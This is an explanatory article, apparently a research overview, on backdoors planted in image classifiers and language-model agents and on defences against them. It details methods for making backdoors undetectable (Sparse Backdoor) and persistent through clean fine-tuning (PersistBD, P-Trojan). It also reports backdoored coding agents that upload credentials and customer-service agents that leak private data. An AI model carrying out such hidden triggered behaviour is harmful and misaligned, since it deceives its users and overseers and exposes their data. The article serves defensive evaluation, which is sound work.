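Here N(0, I) means independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and θ is the amount of extra variation along the secret direction v. Anyone who knows v can detect the extra variation by measuring along it. A defender who doesn't know v can still find it with ordinary principal component analysis if θ is large, but if θ is small, chance fluctuations in all the other directions hide the extra variation. Trying every possible set of columns would work in principle, but if there are 512 columns and v uses 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ sets.

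Goldwasser and colleagues used this problem to hide a backdoor in a network with one layer of random weights. Each neuron i computes max(0, gᵢ·x), and the network answers "yes" if the average of these values exceeds a threshold. To plant the backdoor, a dishonest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from the altered distribution instead of the untouched one.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of v to the input, which spreads the products gᵢ·x more widely in both directions. Since each neuron replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones, the neurons' average output rises and the network outputs "yes". Telling the backdoored weights from clean ones would require solving the sparse PCA problem, even for a defender who also had the training data.

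### Sparse Backdoor

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the idea from networks with a single layer of random weights, which few people deploy, to trained image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It doesn't change the earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of features.

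The attacker first finds a faint pattern that, added to any image, pushes the features along a secret sparse direction s. The attacker then changes the weights w of selected neurons to

w̃ = w + η + ξ·s

The term ξ·s makes a neuron respond to the secret direction s, with a strength ξ drawn at random. In each layer, the neurons that respond most strongly carry the signal to a new secret direction in the next layer. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class. The term η is random noise that hides ξ·s.

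The table gives averages over ten runs for each combination of network and dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals, SVHN contains house numbers and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
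| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack works best on the vision transformer (ViT), where it lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points, compared with 5.9 to 9.1 points on the other two networks. The attack's success on traffic signs varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, but an attacker can repeat the process and publish the best result.

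Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-inversion methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on 90 backdoored models and 90 clean ones. The clean models had received the noise η but not the secret signal. The mean advantage of 0.12 mentioned earlier combines these results:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Clean models flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
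| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse flagged more clean models than backdoored ones, but its mean advantage is still 0.14 because the advantage ignores the sign of each difference. Chance differences in either direction therefore add up instead of cancelling out. With only ten models of each kind per combination, a detector that guessed at random could easily score 0.14. Of the three detectors, only UNICORN seems to have done better than chance.

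### How far the proof reaches

The proof that every efficient detector will fail assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA when the extra variation is small enough. Nobody has proved that assumption. The main support for it is a link to the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers have studied that problem for decades without finding an efficient solution.

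The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the signature-based backdoor. It includes no rate at which a detector's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular size.

In the experiments, the clean models with added noise kept their accuracy to within 0.2 points, while the backdoored ones often lost much more. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, the clean models averaged 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could have separated most of these models by testing them on clean images, and would probably have done better than all three detectors. This test would not help much with the vision transformer, or if the user did not know what accuracy to expect.

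The choice of clean models is also open to question, because the proof compares a backdoored model with the same model plus random noise, not with the model as its developer trained it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy version because it does the same job and has no backdoor. In their tests, the noisy version gave the same label as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

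But a user does not need a sound detector in this sense. Honest publishers have little reason to add noise to the last layers of a finished model, so a defender who has the original weights can subtract them and reject any model with unexplained noise, whether or not the noise hides a signal. This would wrongly reject the clean reference models in the proof, but hardly anyone would publish such models. A defender without the original weights cannot easily check for added noise.

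The construction covers only networks that end in fully connected layers, and the researchers tested it only on image classifiers. They leave open whether an attacker could find suitable triggers for language or speech. According to Choudhary and colleagues, other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for arbitrary networks, including language models, but these require a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

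### Recognising triggered inputs at run time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that triggers it when that input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They model the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on that trigger while leaving its output on almost all other inputs the same. The defender then receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger of a backdoored function or an ordinary input to a clean one.

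If the attacker chose the trigger at random and the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender has a way to detect triggered inputs. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs and trains a fresh copy on the results. The copy will agree with the suspect function on nearly all inputs, but it is unlikely to reproduce the backdoor because the training examples almost certainly did not include the trigger. If the two disagree on a new input, the defender treats that input as triggered. Activation-matched fine-tuning is similar, but it compares internal activity instead of outputs and has no such guarantee.

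Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class can be defended efficiently in this sense. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker could obfuscate the circuit to hide the trigger. Large neural networks can represent very complicated circuits, so the result for learnable classes does not necessarily apply to them.

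The game also differs from a real attack in ways that favour each side. A real attacker can choose a convenient trigger, whereas the defence depends on the trigger being random. But a real trigger usually has to work in many different inputs, such as any source file with a certain comment, and each such input the model receives gives the defender another chance to notice the trigger.

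## Fine-tuning on clean data and measuring what survives

In most experiments, fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor fire less often without removing it completely, as in Gu and colleagues' retrained traffic-sign network. A user therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor that inspection missed. An attacker can also prepare a model so that most of the backdoor's effect survives.

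### Training without the trigger

Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the loss on the user's examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to it, so the training doesn't target the backdoor directly. The backdoor changes only because it shares weights with the behaviour the user is training.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on language models with up to eight backdoors each. The triggers were sequences of three unusual words, and the target behaviours included switching to French and writing in capitals. As a control, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, which had no effect on the backdoors. In other runs, 1% of the texts contained one of the triggers, followed by the text's normal continuation.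 These roughly 200 texts were largely enough to switch off that trigger's backdoor.

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't add such texts on purpose. If the trigger is common, such as a company's name, the user's data may contain it by chance, and training then works directly against the backdoor.

### A first-order estimate

Kurita and colleagues' penalty rests on an estimate of what one clean training step, with learning rate η, does to a backdoor. If L_bd is the backdoor loss, L_cl is the loss on the user's clean data, and G_bd and G_cl are their gradients at the weights θ, the estimate is

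L_bd(θ − η·G_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η · (G_bd · G_cl)

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In a model with only two weights, G_bd might be (2, 0) and G_cl (−1, 3). Their inner product is −2, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.02, which weakens the backdoor slightly. If the inner product were positive, the user's training would strengthen the backdoor.

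Zhan and colleagues use this formula to identify two properties that help a backdoor survive. One is its strength, meaning how low the backdoor loss is at release. A strong backdoor can lose some ground before the model stops showing the target behaviour. Its gradient also shrinks as the probability of the target behaviour approaches 1, so the first clean steps hardly affect it. The other property is gradient compatibility:

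C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

This is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. The more positive it is, the more the user's training strengthens the backdoor.

The formula also suggests that clean fine-tuning would have little effect on a backdoor in dormant neurons, like those that Lazarus edits. Neurons that barely respond to clean inputs receive almost no gradient from clean data. Fine-tuning could still disturb such a backdoor by changing the earlier layers that feed those neurons.

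The estimate becomes unreliable over thousands of steps because both gradients change. Most developers also use optimisers that rescale the gradient before applying it.

### Three coding agents

Zhan and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of a user's complete training, using their credential-stealing coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After training on 2,345 poisoned pairs, each containing an example with the trigger and the same example without it, all three models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

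To simulate an honest developer, the researchers next fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of agents that had solved software problems, none of which came from the tasks used to plant the backdoor. Each update used eight recordings, so the model saw each one almost five times. They then trained each model with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether it fixed the problem or how closely its attempt resembled the correct fix.

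The table also includes a second version of each model, which the attacker had prepared for persistence.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%. The drop during fine-tuning is far too large to be chance, but the changes of one or two points during reinforcement learning could be.

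Reinforcement learning did little to discourage the hidden behaviour, because the agent never encountered the trigger and so lost no reward for that behaviour. It also changed the weights much less than fine-tuning did, with a learning rate at most a hundredth as high and a twentieth as many steps. A longer or more aggressive run might have had a larger effect, either weakening or strengthening the backdoor.

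Two other experiments had similar results. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. In the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt score for the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

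The trigger's position strongly affected the ASR. The figures in the table are for triggers placed at random points in the agent's work. With that placement, the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20%, but this fell to 2% when Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the first possible point. A tester who tried only one position could badly misjudge how much of the backdoor remained.

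### More passes or new data

Further training on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate only slightly, from 20% to 17% after another 3,100 updates and to 16% after 800 more. Zhan and colleagues also took the model at 17% and trained it on 4,871 recordings it had not seen. After 3,100 updates on these, its attack success rate was 2%.

The formula points to a likely explanation. Once a model has nearly memorised its training examples, the clean loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so further passes over those examples hardly move the weights. New examples produce larger gradients. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the new recordings showed failed attempts at the tasks and the run that used them was longer. The researchers also did not establish whether the model remained useful.

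A backdoor may survive fine-tuning better when the attacker's data overlaps with the user's. In an earlier version of the experiment, some tasks could appear in both datasets. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. Some overlap is realistic when the attacker and the user both use public datasets.

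This earlier version also produced the only clear increase during reinforcement learning. With the trigger at the first possible place, the larger model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. In the main experiment, the largest increases were from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, and with 100 inputs both could easily be chance.

### Preparing a backdoor to persist

The method behind the prepared models, called PersistBD, increases both strength and compatibility. The attacker starts with a backdoored model θ and trains an adapter Δ to minimise

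λ₁ · L_bd(θ + Δ) + λ₂ · L_cl(θ + Δ − ε·ĝ) + λ₃ · L_cl(θ + Δ)

and merges the adapter into the weights before release. The first term makes the backdoor stronger, and the last preserves ordinary behaviour. In the middle term, ĝ is the direction in which the backdoor loss rises fastest, so a small step of size ε against it makes the backdoor stronger. The term rewards weights from which this step would also lower the clean loss. When one step lowers both losses, the gradients are compatible.

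The attacker doesn't need the user's data for this. Zhan and colleagues used 1,200 clean recordings from other tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016, and the backdoor loss fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value.

A backdoor's strength and compatibility both seem to affect how well it survives fine-tuning. In a separate set of models with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, the more compatible ones generally survived better. Changing one property also slightly changed the other, so these comparisons do not fully separate their effects.

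Before any clean training, the prepared 7-billion-parameter model showed the target behaviour on 5% of clean inputs. At that rate, a tester who logged every command would need about 60 clean inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload. During reinforcement learning, 100 clean inputs produced no false triggers. A company that tested only its finished agent could therefore miss a sign that was easy to see in the model it downloaded.

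### Small models and optimised triggers

P-Trojan, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), changes the trigger instead of the weights. It searches for trigger tokens that make the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient, then plants the backdoor by ordinary poisoning.

The researchers tested it on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that classify the sentiment of film reviews. After planting each backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, and then on programming and mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at release, after the clean reviews, and after the other tasks.

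| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with a rare-token trigger | 87%, 4%, 2% | 46%, 0%, 0% |
| Poisoning with a trigger optimised for low backdoor loss | 100%, 77%, 29% | 100%, 4%, 17% |
| Direct edit of the weights (BadEdit) | 49%, 53%, 55% | 53%, 54%, 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Fine-tuning on clean data nearly eliminated the simple backdoors but did not weaken P-Trojan. BadEdit's success rates also barely changed, but they were near 50%, which is hard to interpret in a task with two labels. If the target was one of those labels, a model that ignored the trigger could score about the same.

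P-Trojan's perfect ASR in the last stage came from runs in which the user mixed some clean film reviews into the later tasks, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier skill. Without these reviews, the Qwen model's ASR fell to 67%, and its accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. The clean reviews apparently preserved the backdoor along with the skill.

The formula only roughly explains these results. Cui and colleagues measured the similarity between the two gradients on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive value should mean that clean training helps the backdoor. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. One simple backdoor had a similarity of 0.20, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. They measured the gradients only before fine-tuning, and at the last layer's output instead of across all the weights, which may explain why the second result doesn't fit the formula.

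P-Trojan also did less well on a larger agent. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding model, using the overlapping data, 52% of attacks still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. When a model had both P-Trojan's trigger and PersistBD's preparation, all of the attacks still worked.

### A compromised base model

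Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer unknowingly fine-tunes a backdoored agent on clean data. Their customer-service agent had been trained on retail conversations and leaked private data when triggered. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them about airline bookings and the rest about general tool use. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. A backdoored web agent still had an ASR of 100% after fine-tuning on a clean version of the data that the attacker had poisoned.

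The researchers also tried fine-tuning the customer-service agent with an adapter, on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. Again the ASR was 100%.

Zhan and colleagues also cite the "Sleeper Agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code survived reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

### Why the results disagree

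An ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate of 7–20% in the coding agents but more than 90% in the other two kinds of agent. The experiments also differed in other ways.

| | Coding agents | Customer-service agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Short code comment | Privacy notice | Accessibility text |
| Poison in the attacker's data | Half | 50% | 25% |
| Clean data | New tasks of the same kind | Mostly general tool use | The attacker's data without the poison |
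| Clean updates | 3,000 | About 60 to 310 | Up to about 700 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 |
| A success is | A malicious command in the next action | A leak at any point in the task | A leak at any point in the task |

Training length and learning rate probably explain much of the gap. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough estimate of how far training can move a weight. The product is 0.15 for the coding agents and at most 0.0003 for the customer-service agents, so by this estimate the coding agents' weights could move nearly 500 times as far. For the web agents, the product is at most about 0.014, roughly a tenth of that for the coding agents.

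The measures also differ in how many chances each agent had to misbehave. The coding agents had one chance to issue the malicious command, but the other agents could leak data at any step of a long task. If an agent with a 20% chance of misbehaving per action took ten independent actions while the trigger was present, it would misbehave at least once in 89% of tasks. Two models with the same backdoor could therefore get very different scores.

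The attacks also varied in strength. In Boisvert and colleagues' web experiments, models learned readable triggers much more easily than random strings, so the long, readable triggers used there may have produced stronger backdoors than a short comment would.

The film-review experiments partly fit this pattern. Training on clean reviews covers the same narrow task as the backdoor, and it removed most of the simple backdoors. But the result depended so heavily on the trigger that a user could not predict it from the training plan alone.

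### Low success rates and repeated attempts

After all its training, the 7-billion-parameter coding agent with the ordinary backdoor issued the malicious command on 2 of 100 inputs with the trigger in the first possible place. An attacker who can place the trigger in many files doesn't need a high success rate. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

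| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The 87% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 2 successes in 100 tests. The true success rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be between about 20% and more than 99%. Even if none of the 100 tests had succeeded, the true rate could still be 3%, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

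Attempts may also not be independent. For example, the backdoor might always fire in 2% of situations and never in the others. An attacker who repeated one situation 100 times would have only a 2% chance of success, while one who tried 100 different situations would have about an 87% chance. A coding agent that works on many repositories is closer to the second case.

Fine-tuning that lowers the ASR also makes the backdoor harder to find. With an ASR of 100%, a tester who has the right trigger sees the behaviour on the first attempt, but with an ASR of 2%, the tester needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Tests and inspections are therefore more likely to find the backdoor before the user fine-tunes the downloaded model.

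### Pruning suspicious neurons

Pruning removes neurons by setting their output to zero. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, runs a network on clean data, prunes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then fine-tunes what remains. It relies on a pattern that Gu and colleagues saw in their traffic-sign network, where some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. In principle, it should prune the dormant neurons that Lazarus edits.

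Defenders could better identify the neurons a backdoor uses by comparing neuron activity with and without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues point out that this requires triggered inputs, and that methods based on clean data often pick the wrong neurons. If the backdoor also uses neurons that the model needs for ordinary work, pruning them makes the model less useful.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* adapts pruning to chat models with a method called DeCNIP. It searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then prunes the neurons that respond most to those tokens. In tests on six language models, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% while pruning 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

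The reduction is relative, so an attack success rate that started at 100% could still be almost 5% afterwards. At 5%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. DeCNIP also starts from harmful requests, which suits a backdoor that disables refusals. A defender looking for a backdoor that uploads credentials would have to design a different search.

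Its designers conclude that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but in their own results one trigger worked on 66% of prompts when it came first and on 18% when it came last. Anyone testing a pruned model should still try several positions.

### Merging with a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor instead of searching for it. The defender fine-tunes a trusted pretrained model on a small clean dataset and merges the result with the suspect model. In its simplest form, merging averages the weights:

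θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

where t sets the share of the clean model. Lethe normally uses a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to the input, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The table compares Lethe with two older methods on Llama-2, for backdoors in sentiment classification. The figures are attack success rates.

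| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, a trigger split across the prompt | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| BadEdit, a direct edit | 100% | 4.6% | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| ROME, a direct edit | 100% | 5.2% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT, a direct edit | 100% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 1.3% |
| LWP, layer-by-layer poisoning | 73.8% | 3.4% | 49.9% | 4.9% |

Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated four of the five backdoors and had no effect on the fifth. BadEdit was one of the four, but its attack success rate hardly changed in Cui and colleagues' experiments. A user therefore cannot assume that backdoors planted one way always survive better than those planted another way. Fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning in four cases even though it includes a fine-tuning step, so the two methods probably used different training settings.

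Lethe assumes that a customer already has a clean pretrained model and pays an untrusted company only to fine-tune it. The company in the earlier coding-model example is in a weaker position because nobody has checked its base model. If the base model already contains the backdoor, both models being merged contain it.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

In the dummy-backdoor method from Iwahana and colleagues, the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it. The method depends on that backdoor and the unknown one using similar internal mechanisms.

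To test this, the researchers measured how each trigger changed a model's activations and compared the directions of the changes. The backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, and their triggers were random strings, writing styles or sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise because all the triggers led to the same kind of answer.

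Removing the dummy backdoor substantially lowered the attack success rate of the unknown backdoors in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The main experiments used only 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it.

Bouger and colleagues found a similar effect between backdoors with different aims. Training the Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French, and so did removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence kept an average ASR near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

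This limit matters less if the defender also runs Microsoft's scanner, which did best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. A dummy backdoor may help more with broader behaviours, such as answering harmful requests, for which the scanner has no ready-made test. Neither result shows that the method would stop an agent from leaking credentials.

### Removal without detection

Backdoors such as Sparse Backdoor may be impossible to detect in practice, even with access to the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) reports that, for a variety of machine-learning tasks, a defender can neutralise a backdoor without looking for it.

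The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, the way a clock adds hours, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and combines three calls:

1. P computes x + u.
2. P computes y − u.
3. P adds the two results.

The random number cancels out. On a 12-hour clock with x = 5, y = 4 and u = 10, the first two results are 3 and 6, which add up to 9, the same as 5 + 4. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. For large n, the chance of error then falls rapidly towards zero.

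P never receives the original pair of numbers, so an attacker gains little by making it fail on one chosen pair. The user also doesn't need to know whether any inputs are bad, or which ones. But the method requires a way to turn one input into several random ones and recombine the answers, which is possible with addition. It is hard to see how a user could do this with a request to fix a bug in a large program, so the method does not yet help people using general language models.

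### Measuring removal without the trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* sets a stricter goal for removal than a low attack success rate (ASR). The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and its behaviour on clean prompts should not change. A model that responds to the trigger with nonsense fails this standard, even if its ASR is low.

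A user who doesn't know the trigger can't check for either, but can measure what the planned training does to known backdoors:

1. Make a copy of the downloaded model and keep it away from real data and systems.
2. Plant several test backdoors in the copy, with different kinds of trigger and the target behaviours that would do the most harm.
3. Prepare at least one of them for persistence, and make another produce a fixed sentence.
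4. Fine-tune the copy exactly as planned for the real model.
5. Measure the ASR of each test backdoor at several points in training, with the trigger in different positions and many attempts per position.

If the test backdoors survive, the planned training is too weak to rely on. Even if they disappear, an attacker's backdoor may survive, because the attacker may have made it stronger. In the 7-billion-parameter coding model, the same clean training left an ASR of 20% for the ordinary backdoor and 74% for the prepared one, so a user who tested only the ordinary kind would have greatly underestimated the ASR of the prepared one.

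To test a removal method, the user also needs a control copy of the model that receives the same amount of ordinary training without the removal method. Bouger and colleagues could conclude that their removal data had eliminated the backdoors because their control kept its backdoors. Without a control, a user might use a complicated method when plain fine-tuning would have worked as well.

Detectors can help show what remains in the real model if the user calibrates them on similar inputs. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and all of the clean web tasks. This was partly because its baseline for normal behaviour came from general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline requests registered as unusual.

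A detector called BadActs did much better on a Qwen model with a P-Trojan backdoor. It flagged 99% of triggered inputs, but also 10% of clean ones. For an agent that handles 1,000 clean inputs a day, that would still mean about 100 false alarms.

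## Deciding whether and how to use the model

The company with the coding model may now have a clean scan, thousands of clean test results and a fine-tuned copy, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. To decide whether to use the model, it has to combine these results with an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before any checks. It also has to choose what the model will be allowed to do.

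### From a scan result to a probability

Suppose the company assumes a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor. Nobody has measured this figure, so it simply expresses how far the company trusts the publisher. The company then runs a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors, about the rate at which Microsoft's scanner detected fixed-reply backdoors. If p is the prior chance, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

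P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]
P(backdoor | positive scan) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)a]

Among 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of those and passes 12. If it never flags a clean model, it also passes the other 9,900. So a model that passes has a 12 in 9,912 chance of having a backdoor, or about 0.12%.

This result holds only if the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the scanner can detect. If the attacker edited a few neurons and left no poisoned examples for the model to repeat, the scanner might pass all 100 backdoored models, and the chance would stay at 1%. The company doesn't know which kind it faces, so its estimate depends on how likely it thinks each kind is.

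| Share of backdoors that the scanner can see | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| 80% | 0.30% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| None | 1% |

A publisher who plants a backdoor can run the same scanner as the defender before release, so the scanner probably catches a smaller share of backdoored models that are published than of those researchers build to test it.

A second clean scan helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Suppose the chance that a model has a backdoor is 1% before scanning. Clean results from two independent scanners, each with a detection rate of 88% for every kind of backdoor, would lower that chance to about 0.015%. But if both scanners rely on the model repeating its poisoned examples, they will tend to miss the same models. If half of all backdoors are invisible to both, repeating the scans cannot bring the chance below 0.5%.

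How likely a flagged model is to be backdoored depends mostly on the scanner's false-alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in its test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. At that rate, it would flag 2,079 of the 9,900 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a positive scan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
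| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 21% | 4% |

The scanner's designers would have to test it on about 340 clean models without a false alarm before a positive scan could justify even odds that a model has a backdoor. The company doesn't have to wait for those tests, because the scanner also outputs a candidate trigger that the company can insert into ordinary tasks to see what the agent does. If the agent then tries to upload credentials, the company has observed the harmful behavior directly and doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate.

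### Signatures and training records

Provenance is evidence about where a model came from. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "integrity" for the related aim of keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised changes.

The simplest evidence is a digital signature on the model's files. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed these files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the training was clean and, like a matching hash, it offers no protection against a dishonest publisher.

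A signature therefore rules out only some attackers. Suppose the company splits its 1% estimate into 0.3% for someone who swapped the files after release and 0.7% for the publisher or an earlier developer. A valid signature removes nearly all of the 0.3%, leaving only the chance that the attacker stole the signing key, but it doesn't reduce the 0.7%.

A signature also doesn't show which older model the publisher started from. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) describe how companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. One remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of the components that went into a system. Composer 2's first customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 from such a list if Cursor had filled it in honestly.

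Useful training records include hashes of the data, the training code and its settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An outside party should receive them during training, because a publisher could invent a consistent set afterwards. A checker can then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training steps between them and compare the result with the later copy. If someone edited the weights by hand in between, the result should not match the later copy.

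The match is rarely exact. Large computers add up numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. The checker therefore has to allow small differences, and an attacker might hide a small edit among them. The checker should also choose the random numbers, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing only those numbers.

Even an exact repeat of the training shows only that the stated data and code produce these weights. If the data is poisoned, the repeated run will reproduce the backdoor, so someone still has to examine the data. Few customers could afford to repeat a large model's pretraining. The coding company's publisher only fine-tuned an existing model, and repeating that step might be affordable, but it would reveal nothing about the base model.

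### Backdoored weights found in real use

The company would like to base its 1% on past cases, but public reports provide very little evidence. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) wrote in July that the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence". Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises an article in the magazine Rest of World, also reports no documented case in a major Chinese model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique.

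These reports don't cover the many small fine-tuned models and adapters on public hubs. They are also weak evidence about the major models. Those models have so many users that somebody would probably notice a backdoor that fired often, but one triggered only by a rare string could go unnoticed for years.

Some larger numbers in this debate don't measure backdoors in weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, calls backdoored weights an established feature of the open-weight landscape. His evidence is that the security company Protect AI had identified 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. But a suspicious file is not confirmed malware, and malware in a model's files is a different problem from a backdoor in its weights. He also cites an attack affecting 1.5 million model files, which Pillar Security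 disclosed in 2025. That figure seems to be the number of files that could carry hidden instructions, not the number found to carry them.

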